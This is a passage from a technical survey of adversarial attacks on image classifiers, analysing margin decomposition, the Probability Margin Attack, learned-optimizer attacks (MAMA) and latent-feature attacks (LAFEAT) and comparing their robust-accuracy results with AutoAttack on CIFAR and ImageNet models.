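A3 keeps the margin loss and searches for better starting points. In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) argue that the loss itself can steer an attack in the wrong direction, even on a model whose gradients look normal. Their margin decomposition (MD) attack maximizes one term of the margin loss at a time before switching to the full loss. Xie and colleagues later kept this procedure but measured the margin in probabilities instead of logits, which gave the Probability Margin Attack (PMA). Both groups describe their attack as the strongest individual attack available, but neither attack, run alone, beats AutoAttack on more than a couple of models.

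### When one half of the loss drowns out the other

With $z_{\max}$ as the highest wrong-class logit, the gradient of the margin loss is the sum of two terms, one that raises $z_{\max}$ and one that lowers the correct logit $z_y$:

$$\nabla_x (z_{\max} - z_y) = \nabla_x z_{\max} + \nabla_x(-z_y).$$

Ma and colleagues call gradients imbalanced when one of these terms dominates the other and pushes the attack in a poor direction. They illustrate this with a classifier that takes a single number $x$, has two outputs $z_1$ and $z_2$, and predicts class 1 whenever $z_1 \ge z_2$. The classifier correctly predicts class 1 for the input $x = 0$, which the attacker may move anywhere between −2 and +2. Their example is a graph without numerical values, so the numbers below are invented to match its shape.

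| $x$ | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ (correct class) | 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| $z_2$ (wrong class) | 6 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Margin loss $z_2 - z_1$ | +1 | −3.5 | −3 | −1.5 | −1 |

At $x = 0$, a step to the right lowers both outputs but lowers $z_1$ more, so the margin loss rises. The attack keeps moving right until it reaches +2, where the loss is −1 and the classifier is still correct. To get from 0 to the adversarial point at −2, the attack would first have to lower the loss to −3.5, which gradient ascent with small steps won't do. An attack that maximized $z_2$ alone would move left from the start and succeed.

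Random restarts help much less on a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, than in a one-dimensional search, where a few would solve the problem. Ma and colleagues ran PGD with 100 restarts of 400 steps each on 1,000 test images. On the Interpolation defence, this attack left 70.70% of images correctly classified, compared with 72.48% for ordinary 40-step PGD and 45.07% for MD. Adding momentum made PGD slightly worse.

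To measure the imbalance in a real network, they look only at the pixels where the two terms have opposite signs. Let $S_1$ be the pixels where $\nabla z_{\max}$ is the larger of the two, and $S_2$ those where $\nabla(-z_y)$ is. Adding up the size of the combined gradient over each set gives $r_1$ and $r_2$, and the gradient imbalance ratio (GIR) is

$$\mathrm{GIR} = \max\left\{\frac{r_1}{r_2},\, \frac{r_2}{r_1}\right\}, \qquad r_j = \sum_{i \in S_j} \left|\frac{\partial (z_{\max} - z_y)}{\partial x_i}\right| .$$

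Suppose an image had four pixels, with $\nabla z_{\max} = (1, -1, 2, 3)$ and $\nabla(-z_y) = (-4, 3, -1, 2)$. The two gradients have the same sign on the fourth pixel, so it doesn't count. On the first two pixels, the gradient of $-z_y$ is larger in magnitude and the sums are −3 and 2, whose absolute values add up to $r_2 = 5$. On the third, the gradient of $z_{\max}$ is larger in magnitude and the sum is 1, so $r_1 = 1$ and the GIR is 5. A perfectly balanced image would have a GIR of 1.

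Averaged over 1,000 test images, the ratio was much higher on some defences than on a network with ordinary adversarial training. On four of these defences (Interpolation, Feature Scatter, Bilateral and Sensible), 20 steps of PGD on $z_{\max}$ alone fooled the model more often than 20 steps on the full margin loss. This is odd because $z_{\max}$ contains less information about the error the attack is trying to cause. The full loss did better on the network with ordinary adversarial training.

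This agrees well with the A3 experiments on the Interpolation defence, where successful starting directions raised the correct logit as well as the wrong one. On the same defence, Ma and colleagues found an image for which the margin loss stays flat if the attack lowers the correct logit but climbs steeply in the opposite direction.

The GIR doesn't predict how far PGD will overestimate a model's robustness. A defence called MART has a higher GIR than Sensible, yet MD lowered MART's measured robustness by far less than Sensible's. The GIR describes the gradients at one moment, and they can change within a few steps of an attack.

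Imbalance is also hard to detect with the usual checks for gradient masking. These look for signs such as a one-step attack beating an iterative one, random sampling finding adversarial examples that PGD missed, or a perturbation of unlimited size failing to fool the model. None of the four defences showed any of these signs. Ma and colleagues also gave MD's losses to SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from random samples instead of computing them, and its success rate on Interpolation rose from 24.8% to 40.3%. The improvement can't come from the network's computed gradients, because SPSA never uses them.

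### Attacking in two stages

MD spends its first stage on one term of the margin loss and its second stage on both. With $r$ numbering the restarts, it maximises

$$L = \begin{cases} z_{\max} & \text{in the first stage, if } r \text{ is even},\\ -z_y & \text{in the first stage, if } r \text{ is odd},\\ z_{\max} - z_y & \text{in the second stage.}\end{cases}$$

The updates are ordinary PGD steps, with 20 in the first stage and 80 in the second in the main experiments. Within each stage, the step size starts at $2\epsilon$ and falls to zero along a cosine curve, so the attack sweeps the allowed region twice. One can think of the first stage as a long initialisation, like ODI's two steps but aimed at a particular part of the loss. MD only marginally counts as a single attack, because it changes its loss partway through a run.

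The first stage produces most of MD's improvement over PGD when gradients are badly imbalanced. On Interpolation, PGD with the margin loss left 73.12% of images correct and MD left 45.07%. Removing MD's second stage raised its figure only to 45.72%, and reversing the two stages raised it to 47.08%. Larger initial steps also made MD clearly stronger on the four defences where Ma and colleagues varied them. Their PGD baseline used steps of only $0.1\epsilon$, so some of MD's lead over PGD probably comes from its step sizes and not from splitting the loss.

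The multi-targeted form, MD-MT, replaces $z_{\max}$ with the logit $z_t$ of one wrong class at a time and runs 100 steps for each. The ensemble form, MDE, is AutoAttack with MD-MT in place of targeted APGD-DLR and MD in place of Square Attack. It keeps APGD with cross-entropy and FAB. MDE therefore has no gradient-free component, which could matter on a model with severe gradient masking.

### Label smoothing as a cause

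MD lowered PGD's figure the most, by 22 to 28 points, on the Interpolation, Feature Scatter and Bilateral defences. All three use label smoothing, which trains a classifier to give the correct class less than full probability and to share the rest among the other classes. Ma and colleagues suspected that this flattens the wrong-class logits and shrinks their gradients, so that $-z_y$ dominates the loss. To test this, they trained the same network with and without smoothing, once on ordinary images and once on adversarial examples. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images still classified correctly.

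| Training | One gradient step | PGD | MD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.41 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary, with label smoothing | 48.09 | 10.86 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial | 56.88 | 45.32 | 44.70 |
| Adversarial, with label smoothing | 59.10 | 51.15 | 44.54 |

Smoothing added 5.83 points to the adversarially trained network's robustness as measured by PGD. Under MD, robustness fell by 0.16 points, which is too little to conclude anything from a single pair of networks. The second row is the clearest evidence that PGD overstated robustness. PGD left 10.86% of images correctly classified, while MD left none on the same network, and anyone can verify MD's adversarial examples by running them through the network.

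Smoothing also raised the GIR in both cases, though less with adversarial training. This makes imbalance a plausible reason for PGD's failure, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because MD and PGD differ in more than their loss. Ma and colleagues also don't report AutoAttack's figures for the smoothed networks, so the experiment shows that smoothing weakens PGD but not whether it weakens AutoAttack.

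### Only the ensemble was set against AutoAttack

Their main experiments covered 17 CIFAR-10 defences at a budget of 8/255. They compared MD with four untargeted attacks: PGD with cross-entropy, PGD with the margin loss, ODI, and APGD with DLR. MD left fewer images correctly classified than the best of these on all 17 models, by 0.54 to 6.41 points. They compared MD-MT with an older multi-targeted attack and with AutoAttack's targeted DLR component, and it did better than both on 12 models. MDE was the only form they compared with the full AutoAttack ensemble.

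The models are the same throughout, so the table also compares MD and MD-MT with AutoAttack. It covers the six models that Ma and colleagues identify as having imbalanced gradients and four others. The gap is AutoAttack's figure minus MDE's.

| Defence | PGD | MD | MD-MT | AutoAttack | MDE | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | 63.45 | 60.19 | 60.07 | 60.05 | 60.00 | 0.05 |
| UAT | 60.96 | 58.44 | 56.19 | 56.11 | 56.16 | −0.05 |
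| Pre-training | 57.53 | 55.22 | 54.87 | 54.91 | 54.86 | 0.05 |
| TRADES | 54.98 | 52.74 | 52.51 | 52.54 | 52.51 | 0.03 |
| MMA (imbalanced) | 47.96 | 43.82 | 41.45 | 41.51 | 41.34 | 0.17 |
| Interpolation (imbalanced) | 73.05 | 45.07 | 37.54 | 36.46 | 36.55 | −0.09 |
| Bilateral (imbalanced) | 61.20 | 39.39 | 37.03 | 36.61 | 36.48 | 0.13 |
| Feature Scatter (imbalanced) | 69.35 | 42.16 | 36.72 | 36.65 | 36.25 | 0.40 |
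| Sensible (imbalanced) | 60.61 | 39.91 | 34.87 | 34.19 | 33.84 | 0.35 |
| JARN-AT1 (imbalanced) | 19.36 | 17.32 | 16.63 | 16.55 | 16.51 | 0.04 |

MD was weaker than AutoAttack on all 17 models, by 0.14 to 8.61 points. The largest gap was on Interpolation, where MD had greatly outperformed PGD. MD-MT, which tries each wrong class in turn, closed most of this gap. It was stronger than AutoAttack on seven models, by at most 0.06 points, and weaker on the other ten, by up to 1.08 points.

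Differences of a few hundredths of a point mean little here. AutoAttack includes the targeted DLR attack, so it can't do worse than that attack within a single run. Yet on Pre-training, targeted DLR alone left 54.88% of images correctly classified, while AutoAttack left 54.91%. The two figures presumably come from separate runs, so repeating the same attack can change the result by at least 0.03 points. Four of MD-MT's seven wins are by 0.03 points or less.

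MDE was stronger than AutoAttack on 13 models, tied on two and weaker on two. The paper's text mentions only one tie and one loss. It omits the tie on a defence called R-WRN and prints the difference on Interpolation with the wrong sign, so a loss of 0.09 points appears as a win. The median gap over the 17 models is 0.04 points. The four gaps above 0.1 are all on imbalanced models, where one would expect splitting the loss to help. Even so, it didn't help on Interpolation, where both targeted attacks were more than a point weaker than AutoAttack, so its other components evidently broke many images that the targeted attacks missed.

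The A3 results quoted earlier include six of these models under the same budget, and the two papers' AutoAttack figures agree to within 0.03 points. A3 reached lower robust accuracy than MDE on AWP, Pre-training, MMA and Interpolation, but higher on Feature Scatter and Sensible. So on the models with the largest gaps, neither changing the starting point nor changing the loss is consistently better, although A3 used one loss and MDE required four attacks.

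### Measuring the margin in probabilities

PMA uses the same two stages as MD but replaces each logit with the corresponding probability. Its full loss, the probability margin, is

$$L_{\mathrm{PM}} = p_{\max} - p_y = \frac{e^{z_{\max}} - e^{z_y}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

Like the logit margin, it is positive exactly when the model is wrong. It also depends on every logit, through the sum in the denominator. The derivation of its gradient uses the fact that $\nabla p_i = p_i \nabla \log p_i$ for any class:

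$$\nabla_x L_{\mathrm{PM}} = p_y\,\nabla_x(-\log p_y) + p_{\max}\,\nabla_x(\log p_{\max}).$$

The first gradient on the right comes from ordinary cross-entropy and moves the image away from the correct class, while the second comes from targeted cross-entropy and moves it towards the leading wrong class. Adding the two with equal weights would give exactly the gradient of the logit margin, because $\log p_{\max} - \log p_y = z_{\max} - z_y$. Xie and colleagues' loss instead weights each gradient by the model's current probability for its class.

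For the four logits used earlier, 5, 3, 1 and 0, with the first class correct, the probabilities are about 0.862, 0.117, 0.016 and 0.006, so cross-entropy gets over seven times the weight of its targeted counterpart. The next table shows the gradient of each loss with respect to each logit, scaled so that the correct class has a value of −1.

| Loss | Correct class | Leading wrong class | Third class | Fourth class |
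|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −1 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Probability margin | −1 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Logit margin | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The probability margin is a compromise between the other two. The weight it gives each class other than the true one and the leading wrong one is proportional to $p_y - p_{\max}$, which shrinks to zero as the image approaches the decision boundary. The attack therefore gives some weight to several wrong classes while the image is far from the boundary, then concentrates on the leading one as it gets close. Xie and colleagues credit this mixture for the loss's effectiveness. The exact proportions don't seem to matter much, since multiplying $p_{\max}$ by 0.75 or 1.25 in their tests changed PMA's robust accuracy by no more than 0.1 points on any of six models.

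In the first stage, maximizing $-p_y$ produces the same PGD steps as maximizing cross-entropy, because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient and the two gradients differ only by a positive factor. PMA's main experiments used one restart, with 25 steps in the first stage and 75 in the second. In the printed algorithm, the first restart lowers $p_y$, so these experiments ran 25 steps of PGD on cross-entropy followed by 75 on the probability margin, and never alternated between the two halves of PMA's loss. (If the code counts restarts from zero, the first 25 steps used targeted cross-entropy instead.) Splitting the 100 steps among more restarts weakened the attack, by 0.23 to 0.46 points with five restarts.

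### An older idea with a known weakness

Xie and colleagues present the loss as new, but Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, had already used a margin between probabilities. On the TRADES model for CIFAR-10, 100 steps of PGD left 55.61% of images correct with cross-entropy, 54.19% with the logit margin and 53.94% with the probability margin. Their full attack, GAMA, adds a term that rewards moving the probabilities away from their original values:

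$$L_{\mathrm{GAMA}} = p_{\max} - p_y + \lambda\,\lVert p(x') - p(x)\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $\lambda$ starts at 50 and falls to zero over the first 25 steps. With this term and a random start at the edge of the allowed region, a single run reached 53.29%. A version with 20 restarts, some aimed at particular classes, reached 53.01%. That is 0.17 points below the figure Sriramanan and colleagues measured for AutoAttack, and the same as A3's result on this model two years later.

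Carlini and Wagner had tried the probability margin even earlier and preferred the logit margin. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) compared them in attacks that searched for small perturbations that would turn an image into a chosen class. On undefended MNIST networks, attacks using the logit margin always succeeded, while those using the probability margin succeeded only 44% to 74% of the time in the average case, depending on how they kept pixel values within the valid range. The losses ranked in the same order on CIFAR-10.

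The likely reason is that the probability margin, like cross-entropy, loses its gradient when the model is very confident. *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (2022) gives the usual remedy of computing gradients from the logits. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) also recommends logits, because they vary almost linearly with the input, while a loss computed from the probabilities can vary exponentially.

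Adversarially trained classifiers are usually much less confident than undefended ones, which would explain why the probability margin works well on TRADES. But PMA should fail on a network with very large logits, like the one by Atzmon and colleagues. PMA's main experiments cover well-behaved, highly ranked models. They include no networks with very large logits and none of the six models with imbalanced gradients.

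### PMA alone against AutoAttack

Xie and colleagues tested 29 such models from the top of RobustBench: ten for CIFAR-10, eight for CIFAR-100 and 11 for ImageNet. They first used the new loss in plain PGD. On every model, it left fewer images correctly classified than cross-entropy, DLR or the logit margin did. It beat the best of those three by 0.03 to 0.75 points on CIFAR-10, 0.15 to 0.88 on CIFAR-100 and 0.59 to 1.56 on ImageNet. The larger lead on ImageNet fits the idea that considering several wrong classes helps the attack, since each ImageNet image has 999 of them.

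The complete PMA was also stronger than every other single attack in the main comparison, again on all 29 models. Its lead over the runner-up was 0.01 to 0.19 points, based on the listed accuracies. The comparison with AutoAttack, in the last column of the same results, follows a different pattern, which five of the models show.

| Dataset and model | PGD, logit margin | PGD, probability margin | MD | PMA | AutoAttack |
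|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 71.56 | 71.34 | 70.74 | 70.67 | 70.70 |
| CIFAR-10, Mixing | 69.52 | 69.49 | 68.59 | 68.43 | 68.06 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 43.90 | 43.66 | 42.86 | 42.83 | 42.68 |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 59.31 | 57.97 | 57.42 | 57.35 | 57.26 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | 55.01 | 53.61 | 53.34 | 52.82 | 52.66 |

PMA was stronger than AutoAttack on two of the 29 models, by 0.03 points each time. It tied on one and was weaker on 26, by up to 0.37 points. The paper claims three wins on CIFAR-10, apparently counting the tie. On average, accuracy was 0.12 points higher under PMA than under AutoAttack. This is a very good result for an attack with 100 steps and, by Xie and colleagues' measurement, about 3% of AutoAttack's running time. It supports a claim about speed but isn't evidence that AutoAttack overestimates robustness.

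The table also suggests that PMA owes more to the procedure it inherited than to its new loss, at least on the CIFAR models. With the probability margin already in place, changing from plain PGD to the two-stage attack gained 0.52 to 1.06 points across the 29 models. With the two stages already in place, changing from logits to probabilities gained 0.01 to 0.55, with a median of 0.09. The two-stage attack also has its own step-size schedule, so the first figure isn't a measure of the loss switch alone. MD itself was weaker than AutoAttack on all 29 models, by 0.04 to 0.68 points, as it had been on the earlier 17. (Two of MD's inventors are also authors of the PMA paper, so this isn't an independent check.)

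The appendix shows PMA far outperforming A3, but only when both are limited to 100 steps. A3 adapts using results from its earlier restarts, so 100 steps give it little chance to adapt. On the CIFAR-10 network that classifies 91.10% of unperturbed images correctly, the appendix reports 71.27% robust accuracy under A3 and 65.95% under PMA. With its full schedule, A3 lowered robust accuracy on that network to 65.78%. The 71.27% may also be a copying error, since the appendix lists the same number for a different model.

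### Adding one more attack

Xie and colleagues also tried combining PMA with each of 16 other attacks on the CIFAR-10 models, and targeted APGD was the best partner. This pair, which they call PMA+, was stronger than AutoAttack on all 29 models, by 0.02 to 0.15 points and by 0.06 on average, and took about a quarter of the running time.

On CIFAR-10, the PMA+ figures match the version that uses the DLR loss on eight of the ten models, so the attack paired with PMA is essentially AutoAttack's strongest component. PMA+ is therefore close to AutoAttack with PMA in place of the other three components. Since both ensembles include the targeted DLR attack, PMA must break some images that the full AutoAttack ensemble misses, even though PMA alone breaks fewer in total on most models. The gaps between PMA+ and AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 are 2 to 15 of the 10,000 test images. Random variation between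 runs could explain the smallest gaps, but it is unlikely to explain why PMA+ did better in all 29 comparisons.

A longer chain starts with PMA and adds the 16 other attacks one by one. On nine of the ten CIFAR-10 models, it reduced robust accuracy to 0.07 to 0.18 points below AutoAttack's figure, with the last eight attacks contributing at most 0.05 points. On the tenth, Mixing, which combines the outputs of two other classifiers, robust accuracy fell to 67.07%, 0.99 points below AutoAttack's figure. AutoAttack's error can therefore be much larger on an unusual design than on models ranked near it.

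### A million images

PMA needs little computation, so Xie and colleagues could test models on far more images than the usual 5,000 or 10,000. They built CC1M, a set of one million web images from the captioned collection CC3M. They removed placeholders for missing pictures, icons without content, and outliers, which they identified by measuring how closely neighbouring images surround each image. The images have no ImageNet labels, so the test counts a model as robust on an image if the attack can't change the model's original prediction, right or wrong.

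For the top five ImageNet models, this relative robustness fell from above 59% on the ImageNet test images to below 19% on CC1M. The drop is probably because CC1M's web images often show things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and an attack can easily change a prediction that was a poor fit to begin with. The paper treats the drop as a difference between small-scale and large-scale evaluation, but the number of images is probably not the cause, because the result was similar on a sample of ordinary size. AutoAttack would have taken months on the full set, so it was run on 10,000 images drawn at random from CC1M, where it left only 16.3% to 17.6% of predictions unchanged.

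AutoAttack was again stronger, changing 0.10 to 0.76 percentage points more predictions than PMA on all five models. The paper doesn't make clear whether PMA's figures come from the same 10,000 images. If they don't, sampling error of about 0.4 points could explain most of these differences.

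## Attacks that are trained first: learned update rules and latent features

A3, MD and PMA follow only hand-designed rules, while two attacks from 2021 learn part of their method through training. Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack (MAMA) trains a small neural network to choose the steps, and LAFEAT trains extra classifiers on the inner layers of the model under attack. In their papers, both attacks gave lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on every CIFAR-10 model tested, 12 for MAMA and 20 for LAFEAT.

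### A network that chooses the steps

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient to compute each step. Other attacks use momentum or Adam, a common optimizer for training neural networks. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2021) replaced these formulas with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced this approach, called learning to optimize, in 2016, and Xiong and Hsieh applied it in 2020 to the attacks used in adversarial training.

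At step $t$ the network $m_\phi$, with weights $\phi$, receives the gradient $\nabla_t$ of the attack loss and its own memory $h_t$. It returns a direction $g_t$ and an updated memory:

$$[g_t,\, h_{t+1}] = m_\phi(\nabla_t,\, h_t), \qquad x^{(t+1)} = P\!\left(x^{(t)} + \eta\, g_t\right).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $P$ the projection, as in PGD. The network is a long short-term memory (LSTM) network with two layers of 20 units. Each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 pixel values is handled by its own copy of the network, with the same weights as the others but a separate memory. This design keeps the optimizer down to about 5,000 weights, but it also prevents the step for one pixel from depending on the gradients at neighbouring pixels. A final tanh function keeps every entry of $g_t$ between −1 and 1.

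Such a network might learn when to take a smaller step. If the gradient at some pixel changes sign at every iteration, PGD with a fixed step of 2/255 moves that pixel back and forth by 2/255. An LSTM can keep track of the alternation and output 0.2 instead of 1. Yang and colleagues don't analyse the rule their LSTM learned, so this is only a guess at where its advantage comes from.

To train the network, they ran 20-step attacks and adjusted $\phi$ to maximize

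$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(w_t\, L\big(f(x^{(t)}), y\big) - \lambda_t \,\lVert g_t - \operatorname{sign}\nabla_t\rVert_2^2\Big)\right],$$

where $f$ is the model under attack, $L$ is the attack loss and the average runs over images and defences. The attack's result depends only on the last image, but Yang and colleagues set every $w_t$ to 1, which rewards progress along the whole path and can make training easier.

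The second term in the sum penalizes directions that differ from PGD's. Yang and colleagues derive it from a Gaussian prior centred on PGD's step. With $\lambda_t = 0.1$, the optimizer can depart from PGD when doing so raises the loss enough to outweigh the penalty. On the HYDRA defence, training with the penalty was faster and produced a stronger attack than training without it. The final strength was similar for penalty weights between 0.01 and 1.

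To learn from the loss at step 20, training backpropagates through all the earlier steps, including their projections. When a projection clips a pixel value to the edge of the allowed region, the derivative is zero, because a slightly different step would have given the same value. Clipping happens often, since four steps of 2/255 in one direction use up the whole budget of 8/255. After many steps, most of the training signal can vanish. Yang and colleagues avoid this with a straight-through estimator, which still clips the image but treats the derivative of clipping as 1 during training.

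An optimizer trained this way on a single defence is called Basic Meta-Attack (BMA). In a 20-step test with the margin loss, BMA lowered the accuracy of four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models by 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more than PGD did. Adam performed about as well as PGD, and momentum did worse. Repeated runs of BMA differed by at most 0.02 points, so the small improvement is not random. BMA was trained on the same test images that it then attacked, but training on 1,000 of them worked about as well as training on all 10,000, so it can't be relying on memorized images.

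### Preparing for unseen defences

An evaluator would rather not train a new optimizer for every model. MAMA trains one optimizer on four defences, with a procedure meant to make it useful on others. In each round, it picks three of the four at random as the meta-train set and holds back the remaining one as the meta-test set. It then works out what a training step on the three would do to the weights, and maximizes

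$$J_{\text{train}}(\phi) + \mu\, J_{\text{test}}(\phi'), \qquad \phi' = \phi + \rho\,\nabla_\phi J_{\text{train}}(\phi),$$

where $\rho$ is a learning rate and $\mu$ is 1. The held-back defence is scored with the adjusted weights $\phi'$, so the procedure favours changes that improve the attack on three defences and carry over to the fourth.

Yang and colleagues tested this split on four defences not used in training. The defences' accuracy under MAMA was 0.04 to 0.07 percentage points lower than under an optimizer trained on all the training defences together, without the split.

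Plain PGD is a harder comparison. Two of the four defences, Pre-training and FastAT, also appear in the earlier 20-step test, and their figures in the two tests are so close that both presumably used the margin loss.

| Attack, 20 steps | Pre-training | FastAT |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 56.77 | 46.69 |
| BMA, trained on the defence itself | 56.63 | 46.54 |
| Trained on four other defences, no split | 56.81 | 46.75 |
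| MAMA, trained on the same four others | 56.74 | 46.69 |

The optimizer trained without the split was slightly worse than PGD on both models. Adding the split improved the results, but on unseen defences MAMA still did no better than PGD on FastAT and was only 0.03 points better on Pre-training. In this test, the learned rule clearly helped only when it had been trained on the model it was attacking.

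### Twelve wins over AutoAttack

To compare MAMA with AutoAttack, Yang and colleagues combined its learned rule with ODI, the random starting directions that A3 also builds on. MAMA took 100 steps from each of 20 such starts, or 2,000 steps per image. They also ran ODI with the ordinary PGD update for the same number of steps and restarts, so the difference shows what the learned rule adds. They trained MAMA on four of the 12 models they tested: AWP, TRADES, HYDRA and the model by Carmon and colleagues.

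| Defence (CIFAR-10) | In MAMA's training | AutoAttack | ODI | MAMA | Gap | Gain over ODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | yes | 60.04 | 60.10 | 59.98 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Carmon and colleagues | yes | 59.53 | 59.65 | 59.50 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| HYDRA | yes | 57.20 | 57.24 | 57.12 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| TRADES | yes | 53.09 | 53.09 | 53.02 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Pre-training | no | 54.94 | 54.96 | 54.81 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
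| BoT | no | 54.39 | 54.34 | 54.24 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| AT-HE | no | 53.74 | 53.79 | 53.70 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Overfitting | no | 53.42 | 53.42 | 53.37 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Self-adaptive | no | 53.34 | 53.42 | 53.27 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| LS | no | 53.00 | 52.72 | 52.60 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| YOPO | no | 44.87 | 44.94 | 44.82 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| FastAT | no | 43.41 | 43.50 | 43.32 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

MAMA's lead over AutoAttack averages 0.10 points across 12 models, with a median of 0.07. With ODI but no learned rule, the attack beat AutoAttack on two models, tied on two and was 0.02 points weaker on average. Adding the learned rule lowered robust accuracy by a further 0.12 points on average and put MAMA ahead on all 12.

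The learned rule contributes little compared with the starting points. PGD with the margin loss and 20 ordinary random restarts also took 2,000 steps. Replacing its random starts with ODI starts lowered robust accuracy by 0.40 to 2.38 points, while replacing PGD's update with the learned one lowered it by 0.05 to 0.18 points.

The LS model has by far the largest gap, but most of it does not come from learning, since ODI alone was 0.28 points below AutoAttack there. An older multi-targeted attack was also 0.18 points below. LS probably stands for label smoothing, the training method that Ma and colleagues blamed for making PGD overestimate robustness, so it may have the same effect on AutoAttack. However, AutoAttack's 53.00% matches the robust accuracy reported in the defence's own paper, and Yang and colleagues may have copied it instead of rerunning the attack. Without LS, MAMA's average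 lead falls to 0.07 points.

Some of the other gaps depend on which AutoAttack run one uses. Liu and colleagues list 57.14% for HYDRA, not 57.20%, which would cut MAMA's lead from 0.08 to 0.02 points. The LAFEAT paper uses the same lower figure. MAMA still leads on all ten models for which Liu and colleagues list a figure, so it does seem to outperform AutoAttack, even where the size of its lead is doubtful.

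The learned rule improved attacks on unseen models as much as on those in its training set, with an average gain over ODI of 0.12 points on both groups. It also did as well as BMA optimizers trained separately for each model. This seems inconsistent with the 20-step test, in which MAMA barely improved on PGD. Longer runs may favor MAMA because it can shorten its steps, while PGD's step size stays at 2/255. If so, a hand-written schedule that shrinks the steps might do just as well.

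BMA also improved APGD, which sets its own step size, by 0.10 to 0.33 points in 100-step runs, so step size can't fully explain the gains from learned optimizers. However, the optimizers in those runs had trained on the models they attacked. A3 uses PGD's update with a shrinking step size, and on the nine models in both papers, it matched MAMA on one and was stronger on eight, by up to 0.08 points. A3 differs from MAMA in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the update rule, but it does show that an attack can reach these figures without a learned update rule.

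MAMA's advantage over AutoAttack almost disappeared on other datasets. Yang and colleagues applied the optimizer trained on CIFAR-10 to three CIFAR-100 models and two ImageNet models without retraining it. MAMA beat AutoAttack by 0.01 to 0.05 points on four of these models and tied on the fifth. They give no results for ODI alone on these models, so we can't tell whether the learned rule helped.

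### Looking inside the model

An image classifier passes an image through a series of layers, and the last layer produces the logits. The outputs of the earlier layers are called latent features. In *LAFEAT*, Yu, Gao and Xu (2021) argued that attacks missed adversarial examples because they treated the whole network as one function from pixels to logits. A defence may train that function to appear flat to PGD while the latent features remain easy to disturb.

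To see how this could mislead an attack, suppose that one hidden feature separates two classes. The numbers are invented.

| Value of the hidden feature | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output: lead of the correct class | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Simple classifier on the feature: lead of the correct class | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The image's feature value starts at 3. Lowering it at first increases the correct class's lead at the output, so an attack that follows the output's gradient raises the feature instead and never reaches −1, where the model is wrong. A simple classifier that takes the feature as input gives the right direction. Ma and colleagues found the same kind of problem in the margin loss, but here the attacker avoids it by bypassing the last layers.

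Yu and colleagues tested whether real defences behave like this. They chose seven defences with high reported robustness against PGD, attached a small classifier to one block of layers at a time, and ran 100 steps of PGD against that classifier alone. The model itself also misclassified many of the resulting images, even when the attack had targeted an early block. In an undefended network, disturbing the features of the 17th layer caused increasingly large changes in the layers after it.

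Before LAFEAT, *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) found that latent layers of adversarially trained networks are still easy to attack, but its attack based on this finding was only about as strong as PGD. LAFEAT uses the latent features together with the output.

### Combining two sets of logits

Before the attack, LAFEAT trains a classification head for each block while keeping the model frozen. Each head averages each of the block's channels over the whole image, then applies one linear layer to produce $K$ logits. For a block with 640 channels, a CIFAR-10 head has 6,410 weights.

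The attack then uses the head on one residual block, a group of layers whose input is added back to its output. Yu and colleagues found that the second-to-last block was the weakest on most defences, so an evaluator can usually skip searching for the weakest block. One exception was a defence called Polytope, where the sixth block from the end was the best to attack.

Let $z^{o}$ be the model's own logits and $z^{l}$ the logits from the head. Let $\sigma_o$ and $\sigma_l$ be the correct class's lead over the highest wrong class in each set. LAFEAT mixes them into

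$$z = \beta\,\frac{z^{o}}{\sigma_o} + (1-\beta)\,\frac{z^{l}}{\sigma_l}$$

and takes steps that raise the cross-entropy of $z$. If the head already misclassifies the image, $\beta$ becomes 1 for that step and the attack concentrates on the real output. The best mixture differs between defences, so LAFEAT tries several values of $\beta$.

Dividing by the lead solves the scaling problem that makes ordinary cross-entropy fail on very confident models. In the earlier example with logits 5, 3, 1 and 0, the lead is 2, so the divided logits are 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0. If the divisor is treated as a constant, the weight on the correct logit in the cross-entropy gradient is −0.37. Multiplying the original logits by 100 also multiplies the lead by 100, so the weight doesn't change. This loss takes every class into account, unlike the margin loss.

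The rest of LAFEAT comes from earlier attacks. It uses APGD's form of momentum and a step size that decreases linearly from $2\epsilon$ to zero. After an untargeted run, it targets each wrong class in turn, which makes ten runs on CIFAR-10. It does this for six values of $\beta$, so although LAFEAT counts as a single attack, it makes up to 60 attempts on each image. At 100 iterations per run, an image that withstands all 60 goes through 6,000 iterations.

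### Small gaps on most models, large ones on a few

Yu and colleagues tested LAFEAT on 20 CIFAR-10 models and four CIFAR-100 models, and it was stronger than AutoAttack on all 24, by a median of 0.12 points. They took AutoAttack's figures from its public results page in November 2020 rather than running it, so the smallest gap, 0.06 points, may partly reflect differences between runs.

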